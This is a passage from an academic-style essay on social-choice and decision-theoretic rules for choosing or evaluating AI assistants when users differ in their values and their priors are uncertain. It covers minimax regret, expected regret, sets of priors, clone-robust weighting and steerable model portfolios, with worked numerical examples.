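In the 1954 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage interpreted minimax regret as a rule for group decisions. He imagined a group, such as a jury, that must choose one act together and whose members share the same utilities but assign different probabilities to the facts. A member's loss from an act is the expected utility of the act they think best minus the expected utility of the chosen act, both calculated with their own probabilities. The *group minimax rule* picks the act that minimizes the largest of these losses. Savage thought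 that groups might accept the rule if that largest loss was small, since no member would then see the choice as a serious mistake. Nobody could propose an alternative that made every member's loss smaller than that largest loss.

In one of his examples, Peter is sure that 55% of voters backed a measure, and Paul is sure that 55% opposed it. They must place a joint bet on the outcome, but may first look at 1,001 randomly chosen ballots. If they agree in advance to follow the majority in the sample, the largest loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.0008. Each expects the sample to support his view, so both can accept the plan while still disagreeing about how people voted.

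Savage called his reuse of the minimax formulas for groups a pun, "though a fruitful one". The formulas work less well when reinterpreted again for people with different values, because evidence no longer reduces the largest loss. Even if an evaluator learns the exact value weighting of every user in the 90/10 population, M still leaves each of them 0.27 short. So Savage's main reason for accepting the rule applies only if some system is a good compromise.

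Savage also called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or all but one do. He suggested that it might be more democratic to minimise the members' average loss, which would be expected regret with every member counted equally. He also saw that members could lie about their probabilities to influence the result. Stakeholders could likewise lie about their values.

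The philosopher David Gauthier defended a related rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where people bargain over the benefits of cooperation. Each person has a baseline, which is what they would get without an agreement. Each also has a claim, which is the most they could get without pushing anyone else below their baseline. Gauthier measured what a person gives up as

relative concession = (claim − what the agreement gives) / (claim − baseline)

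His rule, *minimax relative concession*, picks the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. He argued that a rational bargainer would refuse to concede more than anyone needs to.

With a = (0.6, 0.2), b = (0.3, 0.4) and baselines of (0.1, 0.05), the claims are 0.6 and 0.4. The second stakeholder makes a relative concession of 0.2/0.35, or 57%, under a, and the first makes one of 0.3/0.5, or 60%, under b, so the rule picks a. If the stakeholders can split requests between the systems, they can do better by sending about 51% to a and 49% to b, so that each concedes 29%.

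This is maximal regret with each person's regret divided by the most that person could gain from an agreement, so the unit of utility cancels out. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Raising the second stakeholder's baseline from 0.05 to 0.1 increases that person's concession under a to 67% and switches the choice to b. Patients who have no alternative to the hospital's assistant would have a low baseline and so a weak claim. Gauthier partly guarded against this by not letting people raise their baselines at others' expense, but that doesn't help someone whose alternatives were poor from the start.

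T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) suggests a defence of maximal regret that doesn't depend on bargaining power. On his view, a choice is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. He decides what is reasonable by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them together. If a stakeholder's objection to a system is that another available system would have served them better, then regret measures the strength of that objection, and minimax regret makes the strongest objection as weak as possible. But some people would say that an objection is also stronger when the person making it is badly off, and giving that enough weight would lead back towards maximin.

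Only people can object or bargain, so these arguments support minimizing the largest regret only over the stakeholders who exist. If none of them cares only about caution, nobody can object to M on that basis. The evaluator should then use M's largest regret among actual stakeholders, which is 0.27 in the 90/10 population, rather than the 0.35 found over the whole simplex. The arguments also give little support to minimax regret for a single unknown user, because the values she might have don't belong to different people with conflicting interests.

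### One large regret against a million smaller ones

Minimax regret does not add up people's objections, which leads to a well-known difficulty. Suppose system X gives one person a regret of 0.5 and a million others no regret, while system Y gives that one person no regret and each of the million a regret of 0.4. Minimax regret ranks Y higher because 0.4 is less than 0.5, even though total regret is 400,000 under Y and only 0.5 under X. If each of the million had a regret of 0.5 under Y, the rule would rank the two systems equally.

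Scanlon gave an example that makes the refusal look better. A technician trapped under equipment at a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon held that we should free him at once, however many people are watching. But the example depends on the large gap between severe pain and missing part of a match. When the regrets are 0.5 and 0.4, each of the million people has almost as much to lose as the one.

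Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2014 for a position between these extremes, in which smaller claims count only if they are large enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A million regrets of 0.4 could then outweigh a single regret of 0.5. A million regrets of 0.001 could not, although they add up to 1,000 and would win under expected loss.

This matches many people's judgments but can produce a cycle. Suppose a smaller claim counts only if it is at least half as large as the competing one, and the evaluator can spare only one group its regret:

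| Group | People | Regret each | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Second | 10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Third | 100 | 0.16 | 16 |

The second group's claims are large enough to count against the first's, and their total is higher, so the second group beats the first. The third beats the second for the same reason. But 0.16 is less than half of 0.50, so the first group beats the third. Savage's first postulate, a basic axiom, rules out such cycles, so an evaluator who finds these judgments convincing has to violate it.

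The objection is even harder to answer for a single unknown user. With the same numbers, Y would almost certainly leave her 0.4 short to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of leaving her 0.5 short. Nobody would want that for themselves, so an evaluator who trusts the prior has little reason to use minimax regret for one user.

### When the weights express doubt about morality

A developer may also be unsure which values are right. The usual counterpart to minimising expected loss is then *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Each moral theory assigns every option a number for how strongly it recommends that option. The developer averages each option's numbers, weighted by her confidence in each theory, and picks the option with the highest average.

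Suppose she must decide whether a medical assistant may tell a frightened patient a comforting lie. She has 90% confidence in a theory under which only well-being matters and the lie is worth 1. She has 10% confidence in a theory under which lying is a serious wrong and the lie is worth −20. Telling the truth is worth 0 under both. The lie's average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so she forbids it, although she thinks the lie is probably right. Defenders of the method compare this to refusing a medicine that will probably help but has a 10% chance of doing great harm.

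The answer depends on the −20. If the lie had scored −2 on the same scale under the theory that condemns lying, the average would be 0.7, and the developer would allow the lie. That theory may determine how bad a lie is compared with a broken promise, but not how its units compare with units of well-being in a rival theory. Comparing people's utilities raises a similar problem. Harsanyi argued that two people's utilities are comparable because the same psychological laws govern both, so that with your biology and history I would have your preferences. His argument doesn't apply to moral theories, which have no biology or history. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour scaling theories so that their values have the same variance, but the scale then depends on which options the evaluator includes.

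If each theory's stakes are measured on its own scale, an extreme theory may dominate. A theory with 1,000,000 units at stake contributes 1,000 to the average even if the developer has only 0.1% confidence in it, which outweighs a rival theory with a few units at stake. Maximal regret is even more vulnerable to extreme theories because it ignores confidence. A theory with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true would still determine the choice if its stakes were the largest.

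A common scale keeps an improbable view from dominating expected loss, but not maximal regret. With value weightings on the simplex, the regret under any view is limited, because the weights sum to one and the scores have fixed limits. Suppose the developer is 1% confident that only caution matters. This view adds only 0.008 to A's expected regret, but it is enough to make A's maximal regret 0.80. An evaluator using maximal regret therefore has to leave out implausible views, just as they would leave out implausible stakeholders.

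There is little reason to use maximal regret when the weights describe a developer's uncertainty about moral theories. Acting against a theory doesn't wrong the theory, though it might wrong the people who hold it. If 30% of users believe that caution should come first, a developer who is 70% sure they are wrong can't treat their disagreement as merely her own uncertainty.

### Negotiating standards instead of aggregating preferences

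Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, common in this debate, that an AI system should serve some combination of everyone's preferences. They argue that stakeholders should instead negotiate standards for each system's role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming other people.

One reason they give is that collected preferences may not measure what matters. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether it should. Another is that people can't always compare two options even for themselves, let alone across people. They also argue that no developer has an incentive to serve everyone impartially, and that trying to build one system that does would dangerously concentrate power.

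On this view, labellers who rate answers as harmless or truthful are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives a medical example in which nurses may emphasise care of the whole patient and physicians may emphasise accurate diagnosis, while both accept principles such as patient autonomy. Aggregating their preferences could hide this difference.

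Negotiated standards can reduce the conflict between the two criteria without replacing them. Suppose the stakeholders agree on a minimum caution score of 0.5. This excludes A, which had the lowest expected regret in the 90/10 population. If regret is measured only against the permitted systems, M beats B on both criteria. M's expected regret is 0.027 and its maximal regret over the whole simplex is 0.35, compared with 0.333 and 0.45 for B. If the minimum were 0.7, only B would remain, and the helpfulness-minded majority would be served less well. The stakeholders would need to know how much less well before accepting the standard, so average and largest regrets measured against all the systems, including A, would still be useful.

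Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for different rules within the agreed standards. For judgments about harm, they suggest that developers might give priority to the people most directly affected, or even put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. They add that those most affected may know more about the harm, which an evaluator who minimises expected loss could also accept as a reason to give them priority.

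People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that separate systems are often enough where one person's system hardly affects anyone else, and that people can agree on a few standards more easily than on a scale for ranking all outcomes. Li points out that negotiation puts the burden of stating their values on communities, so it may favour those already well organised.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using standards that people *would* agree to, which would avoid much of the work of real negotiations. But Harsanyi, Rawls and Gauthier all asked what rational people would agree to, and they reached average utility, maximin and minimax relative concession respectively, so a developer who relies on hypothetical agreement still has to choose among these rules. Savage also objected to using his own group rule when the members are not consulted, because people can't be expected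 to keep disappointing contracts that they might have made but didn't.

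## What can be done when the prior is uncertain or contested?

Expected loss requires a prior, and people can doubt or dispute any prior over other people's values. Maximal regret avoids that dispute, but it uses no evidence about which values are common. Several rules lie between the two. Some replace the single prior with a set of priors, and others limit how far the worst case may depart from the evaluator's best estimate.

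The assistants are again A = (1.0, 0.2), B = (0.2, 1.0) and M = (0.65, 0.65), and users put a weight of either 0.9 or 0.1 on helpfulness. If p is the share of users who put 0.9 on helpfulness, the expected regrets are 0.64(1 − p) for A, 0.64p for B and 0.27 for M. A therefore has lower expected regret than M when p is above about 58%.

### Where priors come from

Usage records are the easiest source to collect, but they leave out people who stopped using the system because it served them badly. Suppose 55% of a clinic's patients are helpfulness-minded, so M has the lower expected regret. If the clinic installs A anyway and half of the caution-minded patients stop using it, 71% of the users in the records will be helpfulness-minded. An evaluator who relies on those records will conclude that A was the right choice.

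A survey can reach people who don't use the system, but it has sampling error, which matters mainly near the break-even point. If 62 of 100 randomly chosen patients are helpfulness-minded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 72%, which doesn't settle the choice between A and M. If 90 of 100 are, the interval runs from about 84% to 96%, which is enough to settle it. Before a system has any users, the evaluator may have to ask experts instead, and a hospital manager might estimate 90% while a patients' advocate estimates 30%.

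Developers who train on people's comparisons between answers use a prior even if they never chose one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats the weight on each person's welfare as an explicit choice, and points out that standard RLHF largely sidesteps this choice by pooling everyone's comparisons anonymously. The paper finds that pooled training has the same expected effect as a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants, if people make comparisons without random error and each person's share of the comparisons is the same for every kind of question. These shares then act as the prior. If people who prioritize helpfulness are 90% of users but supply only half of the comparisons, training treats them as half of the population.

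An evaluator with none of these sources may fall back on a uniform prior, which looks neutral because it favours no weighting over any other.

### Why a uniform prior isn't neutral

With two objectives, a uniform prior has a mean weight of one half on each, and M has the highest average utility. Suppose the testers instead report caution as two objectives, "warns of danger" and "admits doubt", and every assistant gets its old caution score on both. A uniform prior over the new weight simplex has a mean weight of one third on each objective, so the mean weight on helpfulness drops from one half to one third, and B now has the highest average utility.

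| | Average utility, two objectives | Average utility, caution listed twice | Maximal regret, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| M | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Listing helpfulness twice instead would make A win. A developer who can influence the list of objectives can therefore influence which assistant wins without changing the assistants themselves. Laplace's rule had the same weakness when an evaluator listed one stakeholder under two names.

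Maximal regret stays the same because the new corner of the simplex is a copy of an old one. This is guaranteed only for exact copies. If M scored 0.9 on warnings and 0.4 on admitting doubt, its average caution score would still be 0.65, but someone who cared only about admitting doubt would lose 0.6 by getting M instead of B. Splitting an objective into parts can raise a system's maximal regret but never lower it, because the larger simplex still includes all the old weightings.

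Researchers who combine many tasks into one benchmark score have a similar problem, since ten nearly identical tasks favour models that are good at that kind of task. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a method in which near-duplicates share weight. Each task is a point in a space where similar tasks are close together, and is surrounded by a ball of radius r. Where balls overlap, the shared volume is split equally among their tasks. A task's weight is its share of the total volume covered by the balls.

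If the two caution objectives are exact copies, their balls coincide and they share one ball's votes. Each gets a weight of a quarter, helpfulness gets a half, and M wins again. (With one fixed system for everyone, only the prior's mean matters, so these weights are all that an evaluator needs to rank the assistants.)

This repair is only partial, because the result depends on the radius r and on how similar the objectives are. Suppose the objectives lie on a line, with helpfulness far away and the two caution objectives a distance d apart. If d is at most 2r, helpfulness gets a weight of 2r/(4r + d). B overtakes M once d exceeds about 0.57r, so two evaluators who choose different radii can still disagree. Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the user choose how to measure distance. Their existence proof covers ordinary Euclidean distance. They estimate the weights by random sampling because computing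 them exactly may take too long.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that some attractive properties conflict. Suppose there is one distant task and a tight cluster of three. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, the third should get half of the cluster's weight, or a quarter of the total. If the three form an equilateral triangle, each should get a sixth of the total. But as the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become almost indistinguishable, so a method that meets both expectations must sometimes give very different weights to tasks in nearly identical arrangements. To avoid this, they give up part of the requirement about how clusters share their weight. Their method doesn't show that helpfulness and caution deserve equal weight to begin with.

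Duplicates in training data can also change how answers are ranked. Standard RLHF ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data. Suppose people prefer X to Y 60% of the time and Y to Z 75% of the time, and are evenly split between X and Z. Y ranks first, with an average win rate of 57.5% against 55% for X. Adding a near-copy of Y, which ties with Y and does equally well against the others, raises X's average to 56.7% and lowers Y's to 55%. X now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

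In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard RLHF has this weakness in general. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others. In a test with answers and preferences generated by language models, near-copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than those of the alternative. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that these weights can jump when two answers become identical, and that similar answers may get very different weights.

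### Using a set of priors

An evaluator who can't defend one prior may still be able to rule many out. The priors she treats as possible form an *ambiguity set*. *Minimax expected regret* picks the system whose largest expected regret over that set is smallest. The rule ranks systems as expected loss does if the set contains a single prior, and as minimax regret does if it contains every prior. Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed working with sets of priors in the early 1950s, and statisticians now call the general approach Γ-minimax.

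| Possible values of p | A: largest expected regret | B | M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 0.064 | 0.576 | 0.27 | A |
| 60% to 90% | 0.256 | 0.576 | 0.27 | A |
| 50% to 90% | 0.32 | 0.576 | 0.27 | M |
| 0% to 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.27 | M |

Only the lower end of the range affects the choice between A and M, so the evaluator needs to decide whether shares below 58% are credible, but not whether the upper end should be 85% or 95%.

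The table measures each user's regret relative to the assistant that suits that user best. An evaluator who must choose one assistant for everyone could not avoid all of this regret even if she knew p exactly, so she might instead measure regret relative to the best single assistant under each prior. Halpern (2018), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, initially describes expected regret this way, but his formal definition compares options state by state, as the table does.

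Measuring from the best single assistant switches the rule's choice to A for the range from 50% to 90%. A falls at most 0.05 short, when p is 50% and M would have been better, while M falls up to 0.206 short, when p is 90%. The rule keeps picking A until the lower end of the range drops to about 34%. The two ways of measuring always rank the assistants the same way under a single prior, but the gap between the two measurements varies across priors, so the rankings can differ with a set of priors. Measuring from the best single assistant makes sense if the evaluator's only worry is that she has the wrong prior. Measuring from each user's own best assistant also includes what users lose when one system serves different people.

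If she mostly trusts one prior, she can use *ε-contamination*. She mixes her prior with an unknown distribution, which gets a share ε of the total probability, and assumes the worst about that distribution. The worst it can do is put everything on the stakeholder with the most regret, so a system's score is

(1 − ε) × expected regret + ε × maximal regret

With the 90% prior, this is 0.064(1 − ε) + 0.80ε for A and 0.27(1 − ε) + 0.35ε for M. The two are equal when ε is about 31%, so she picks A if her distrust of the prior is below that and M if it is above. These figures are based on an unknown distribution that can include people who care about only one objective. If she allows only the weightings that users actually hold, the largest regrets are 0.64 for A and 0.27 for M, and she switches from A to M at about 36%.

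Gilboa and Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility*, which they derived from axioms in 1989, compares utilities instead of regrets. It picks the system whose lowest expected utility over the ambiguity set is highest. If p is between 60% and 90%, the lowest expected utility is 0.664 for A and 0.65 for M, so the rule picks A. If the range widens to between 50% and 90%, A's lowest expected utility falls to 0.60 and the rule picks M. The rule agrees with minimax expected regret here because both kinds of user get 0.92 from their best assistant, so regret is always 0.92 minus utility.

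The two rules disagree when one stakeholder does badly whatever the evaluator chooses. Suppose the evaluator is comparing the earlier systems P = (0.9, 0.2) and Q = (0.3, 0.3), and people like the first stakeholder make up between 10% and 50% of the population. P's lowest expected utility is 0.27 and Q's is 0.30, so Q is better under maxmin expected utility. But P's largest expected regret is 0.09 and Q's is 0.30, so P is better under minimax expected regret. As in the versions without priors, adding systems to the comparison can reverse a regret ranking, and mixing systems can reverse a maxmin ranking.

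The *Hurwicz rule* is less pessimistic because it blends the lowest value, with weight α, and the highest, with weight 1 − α. If the evaluator uses no information about population shares, A and B each score 0.28α + 0.92(1 − α), and both beat M when α is below about 42%. She then can't choose between A and B, even if nearly everyone is helpfulness-minded. Applying the blend to expected utilities over an ambiguity set solves this. For p between 50% and 90%, A scores 0.60α + 0.856(1 − α) and beats M unless α is above about 80%, while B never scores more than 0.60. The evaluator still has to choose α, and she can't derive it from facts about the users.

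### Giving some priors less weight

An ambiguity set treats every prior inside it alike and excludes all others. Halpern gives the example of someone who thinks a coin is slightly biased and takes the chance of heads to be between 1/3 and 2/3. She has no good reason to accept 2/3 and reject a number just above it, and the range can't express her view that the chance is probably close to 1/2.

Sets of priors can also prevent learning. The standard method updates each prior in the set separately. But under each prior, the chance of heads is fixed and the tosses are independent, so seeing 12 heads in 20 tosses doesn't change the prediction for the next toss, and the range stays at 1/3 to 2/3. Similarly, an evaluator who starts with p between 50% and 90% would keep that range, and keep choosing M, however many users she surveyed.

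She could put a second prior on the possible values of p, but averaging over it gives a single number again. A uniform distribution between 50% and 90% has a mean of 70%, so if she minimized expected loss, she would choose A as if she knew that p was 70%. Halpern objects that this removes her uncertainty from the decision. He asks why someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias should believe that its expected chance of heads is exactly 1/2.

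Halpern and Leung's *weighted regret*, which they used to repair plans that fail when information arrives, also applies here. Each possible p now has its own weight, which multiplies the expected regret under that p. The weight falls if p predicted the survey result poorly.

Suppose she starts by giving every p between 50% and 90% full weight, and so picks M. She then surveys ten users, and seven are helpfulness-minded. This result is most likely if p is 70%, so 70% keeps its weight of 1, while the weight of 50% falls to 0.44. A's largest weighted regret drops from 0.32 to about 0.21, while M's stays at 0.27, so she switches to A. If only six of the ten had been helpfulness-minded, A's largest weighted regret would have been about 0.274, and she would narrowly have stayed with M.

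Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed dropping priors that explain the evidence too poorly, which requires choosing a cut-off. After the survey with seven helpfulness-minded users, a cut-off at half of the best prior's likelihood keeps values of p down to about 52%, and minimax expected regret still picks M. A cut-off at 80% of that likelihood keeps only values above about 60%, and the rule picks A. Halpern and Leung call such a cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and their method of weighting priors doesn't need one.

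Weights like these suit regret better than utility. A small weight makes a regret matter less, but it makes a positive utility look worse, so a rule that maximises the lowest weighted utility could end up following the least plausible prior. Even with regret, Halpern and Leung recommend their updating method only if the source of the evidence is stable. If the mix of users changes from month to month, old surveys shouldn't keep lowering the weights of priors that may now be right.

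### Limiting how far the weights can move

An evaluator can also start from one value weighting and ask how badly a system would do if the weights moved a little against it. In *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a similar idea steers a language model while it writes. The user describes several objectives and gives each a weight. As the answer grows, the method estimates how well the text so far meets each objective, by comparing how probable the model finds that text with and without an instruction to pursue the objective. An imaginary adversary then picks new weights w that minimise

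w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + τ × D(w, w₀)

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the estimates, w₀ is the user's own weighting, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far w has moved from w₀. The number τ sets the price of moving. The solution multiplies each of the user's weights by e^(−R/τ), using that objective's own estimate, and rescales the results to sum to one. Objectives that the text has neglected therefore gain weight.

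For example, suppose the estimates are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for caution, and the user gave them equal weight. With τ = 1, the weights become 0.27 for helpfulness and 0.73 for caution. With τ = 10, they hardly change, becoming 0.48 and 0.52. If the user had started with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for caution, τ = 1 would give 0.77 and 0.23, so helpfulness would still have the larger weight.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 945 queries, each with four equally weighted objectives. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each objective. With a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the score on the worst-served objective averaged 2.25, compared with 2.11 for the best rival method and 2.00 for listing the objectives in the prompt. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores were 3.42, 3.39 and 3.23. The average over all four objectives also rose slightly.

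Only part of the gain comes from the adversary. In a smaller test on Qwen3-0.6B, keeping the user's weights fixed lowered the worst score from 1.87 to 1.80 and the average from 2.99 to 2.88. The method did best at τ = 1. Smaller values risked making the weights unstable, and larger ones rebalanced the objectives poorly. The experiment treated the user's weights as known and focused on the worst-served objective, not the worst-served person. It therefore shows that a limited adversary can work inside a language model, but doesn't test how well one protects people whose values the developer has misjudged.

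An evaluator could use the same penalty to compare finished systems. In the 90/10 population, the mean weighting is (0.82, 0.18). If the adversary starts from that weighting and tries to lower each assistant's utility, M still scores 0.65 because it scores the same on both objectives. A's score falls as τ shrinks, and it is lower than M's once τ is below about 0.32. Like ε, τ measures distrust, but it is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the units of the scores.

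### When people disagree about the prior

When several people are each confident in a different prior, the simplest response is to average the priors. If the hospital manager says that p is 90% and the patients' advocate says 30%, the equally weighted average is 60%, and A has the lower expected loss. If the advocate's estimate gets more than about 54% of the weight, the average falls below the break-even point and M has the lower expected loss.

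The weights on people's estimates should depend on how much each person knows. They need not match the weights on people's interests, since a patient who forecasts badly has as strong a claim to good treatment as one who forecasts well. But even when a group sets both kinds of weights carefully, the result can conflict with what every member wants. For example, both hospital wards in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem wanted an assistant that was certain to lower their combined utility.

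Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that this conflict is general. Suppose two people give an event probabilities p₁ and p₂ and have utilities u₁ and u₂. The group uses a probability q and a utility c₁u₁ + c₂u₂. By Harsanyi's reasoning, a group that respects unanimous preferences must value every gamble as a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with some weights a₁ and a₂. If gambles can vary each person's utility independently, the terms containing u₁ must match:

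q × c₁ = a₁ × p₁ (if the event happens)

(1 − q) × c₁ = a₁ × (1 − p₁) (if it doesn't)

Adding the two lines gives c₁ = a₁, so q must equal p₁ unless c₁ is zero. Likewise, q must equal p₂ unless c₂ is zero. So if the two people's beliefs differ, the group can give weight to only one person's interests.

Mongin proves that, under a weak version of the unanimity condition and some technical restrictions, the only possible rules are dictatorial, meaning the group adopts one member's preferences. Under a stronger version, no rule is possible. The result has exceptions. If everyone has the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If everyone has the same utility function, as in Savage's jury, the group can average their probabilities without contradicting a unanimous preference. The difficulty comes from combining different beliefs with different values, and stakeholders in an AI system usually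 differ in both.

One response is to let the group reject some unanimous preferences. As *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts, Mongin later blamed the impossibility on "spurious unanimity", in which differences in belief and differences in value cancel out. The wards agreed only because each expected the other to lose. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition, the group's probabilities and utilities can both be weighted combinations of its members'.

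*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes another test, based on the idea that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't. A unanimous preference counts only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. In the ward example, the ward that the assistant suits gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.4, so a ward should want the assistant only if it has more than a 57% chance of being the one that gains. No single belief can give both wards a chance that high, so the evaluator may ignore their agreement. If the gain were 0.5 instead, a belief that each ward had an even chance would justify the assistant for both, and their agreement would count.

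The conflict remains even if the members stop using expected utility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a wide class of preferences covering many models of choice under uncertainty. He finds that consistent aggregation is impossible unless all the individuals and the decision maker maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.

The evaluator could instead keep everyone's estimates separate and use them as her ambiguity set. With the manager's 90% and the advocate's 30%, A's largest expected regret is 0.448, so she would choose M under minimax expected regret, whereas the equally weighted average led to A. If every estimate were above 58%, she would choose A under either method, because A's expected regret would be below M's for each estimate. With separate estimates, she doesn't have to decide how much each person's opinion counts, but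 one person with an extreme estimate can determine the choice.

### Are ranges easier to agree on than numbers?

Choosing an ambiguity set can be as contestable as choosing a prior. Lowering the bottom of the range for p from 60% to 50% changes the choice from A to M, so a developer who has built A has a reason to argue for 60%. Halpern and Leung make a similar objection, that any set of priors draws a sharp line between what is possible and what isn't. Their weights soften that line but also need starting values. Even the seemingly neutral choice of giving every prior full weight requires the evaluator to decide which priors to include.

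People who disagree about a number can often accept the same range. Someone who thinks that p is 65% and someone who thinks it is 85% can both accept a range from 60% to 90% without giving up their own estimates. They also don't need to agree on its exact endpoints, because any range entirely above 58% leads to A.

This helps less when estimates are far apart. A range that includes everyone's estimate may be so wide that the rule behaves like maximal regret, and people who want M have a reason to report low estimates. The evaluator can require evidence for each estimate, but then she has to judge it. Agreement is most likely when p is a population share, because a larger survey can show whether fewer than 58% of users are helpfulness-minded. If the prior is a degree of confidence in rival moral views, no survey can narrow the range, and people who disagree about the prior may disagree just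 as much about which priors to allow.

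## What changes when the system can adapt to each user or ask what they want?

People who disagree about what an assistant should do don't always have to share the same assistant. A developer can build a steerable system that each user sets to their own value weighting, or offer several models and let users choose. A user's regret is then the loss that remains with the setting or model that suits them best. Average regret depends on the whole prior, not only its mean, and the person with the largest regret may have mixed values rather than care about a single objective.

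### Scoring a set of systems

Let S be the set of settings or models that users can choose from, and let S* be everything the developer could have offered. The two measures that Zintgraf and colleagues proposed can be written as

expected utility of S = average over w of [max over s in S of w · V(s)]

maximal utility loss of S = max over w of [max over s′ in S* of w · V(s′) − max over s in S of w · V(s)]

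Suppose a company can afford to maintain two of the assistants A = (1.0, 0.2), B = (0.2, 1.0) and M = (0.65, 0.65). If it could keep only one, it would minimize worst-case regret by choosing M, which limits any user's regret to 0.35. But the best pair is A and B, which limits it to 0.05. Any pair that includes M has a worst-case regret of 0.35, because M is the best remaining option for a user who cares only about what the missing assistant does best.

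With A and B on offer, the user who loses most weights helpfulness and caution equally. This user gets 0.60 from either assistant and would have got 0.65 from M. The worst weighting is therefore in the middle of the simplex, whereas for a fixed system it can always be found at a corner. The corner argument fails here because different users can choose different settings, but it still holds among users who choose the same one. For them the set behaves like a fixed system, so the largest loss is at a corner of the region that such a group occupies. With two objectives, that corner is either an end of the line or a point where users switch from one setting to another.

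Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, use this fact to decide what to train next. Their algorithm starts with a policy for one objective. In our example, this would be A, trained for helpfulness. The algorithm then trains for caution and finds B. Users switch between A and B at h = 0.5, where h is the weight on helpfulness, so the algorithm trains at that weight and finds M. Training at the new switching points, 0.4375 and 0.5625, finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

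When the algorithm has several points to choose from, it starts at the one where combining its existing policies is expected to bring the largest improvement. In each situation, the combined policy takes the action with the highest value under any existing policy, which guarantees that it does at least as well as the best of them. Alegre and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a complete set in finitely many steps if every training run finds the best policy. If training is imperfect, they can still bound the remaining loss.

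A complete set, called a *coverage set*, contains a best policy for every weighting, so its maximal utility loss is zero, but only in the environment where it was trained. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) found that leading algorithms generalised poorly across tasks with different starting conditions and dynamics. They extend the definition to require, for each weighting, the policy with the highest average utility across environments. This protects every kind of user, but lets a user's good results in one environment make up for bad results in another.

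### Why the whole prior matters

Priors with the same mean can now give different results, because each user picks the best setting before the evaluator takes the average. In the table, the mean weight on helpfulness is always 0.5:

| Prior | Expected utility of A and B | Expected utility of A and M |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at h = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Half at each corner | 1.00 | 0.83 |

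A and M are the better pair if everyone has balanced values, but A and B are better if people's values differ. An evaluator of a steerable system therefore has to know how varied its users' values are.

Many researchers sidestep this by drawing weightings uniformly from the simplex. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) describes training methods that do so, and *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests its language models on uniform draws.

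When there are many objectives, drawing users' weightings uniformly produces hardly anyone with a strong priority. With four objectives, half of all draws put more than half of the weight on one objective, but with 19, only about one in 14,000 does. An evaluator who estimates maximal utility loss from 1,000 draws over 19 objectives therefore has about a 7% chance of including even one such user. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by adding the corners of the simplex and points on its edges to the weightings they use to select models.

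Bonin and colleagues measure something between the average and the maximum. Their *abandoned preference mass* is the share of weightings for which a system delivers less than 90% of a baseline's utility. They used it to study a training shortcut called relabelling. Suppose a simulated hopping robot is asked to balance speed against energy use but falls over almost at once. Relabelling trains the robot as if someone had asked for whatever trade-off it achieved. After many such falls, the robot has learned about only a narrow range of trade-offs, although users can still request any weighting.

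Relabelling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and better in one. Using a blend of 75% requested weighting and 25% achieved weighting restored 16 of the 19 to their baseline and cut the share of weightings abandoned from 69% to 6%. Unlike maximal utility loss, this share shows how widespread poor service is. But it equals the share of users affected only if users are spread evenly over the simplex.

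### Covering every weighting with a few models

Training a separate language model for every user would cost too much. Kim and colleagues propose PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), a method for finding a small set of models that includes a nearly optimal one for every weighting. A model's value to a user is its score under that user's weighting, minus an optional penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

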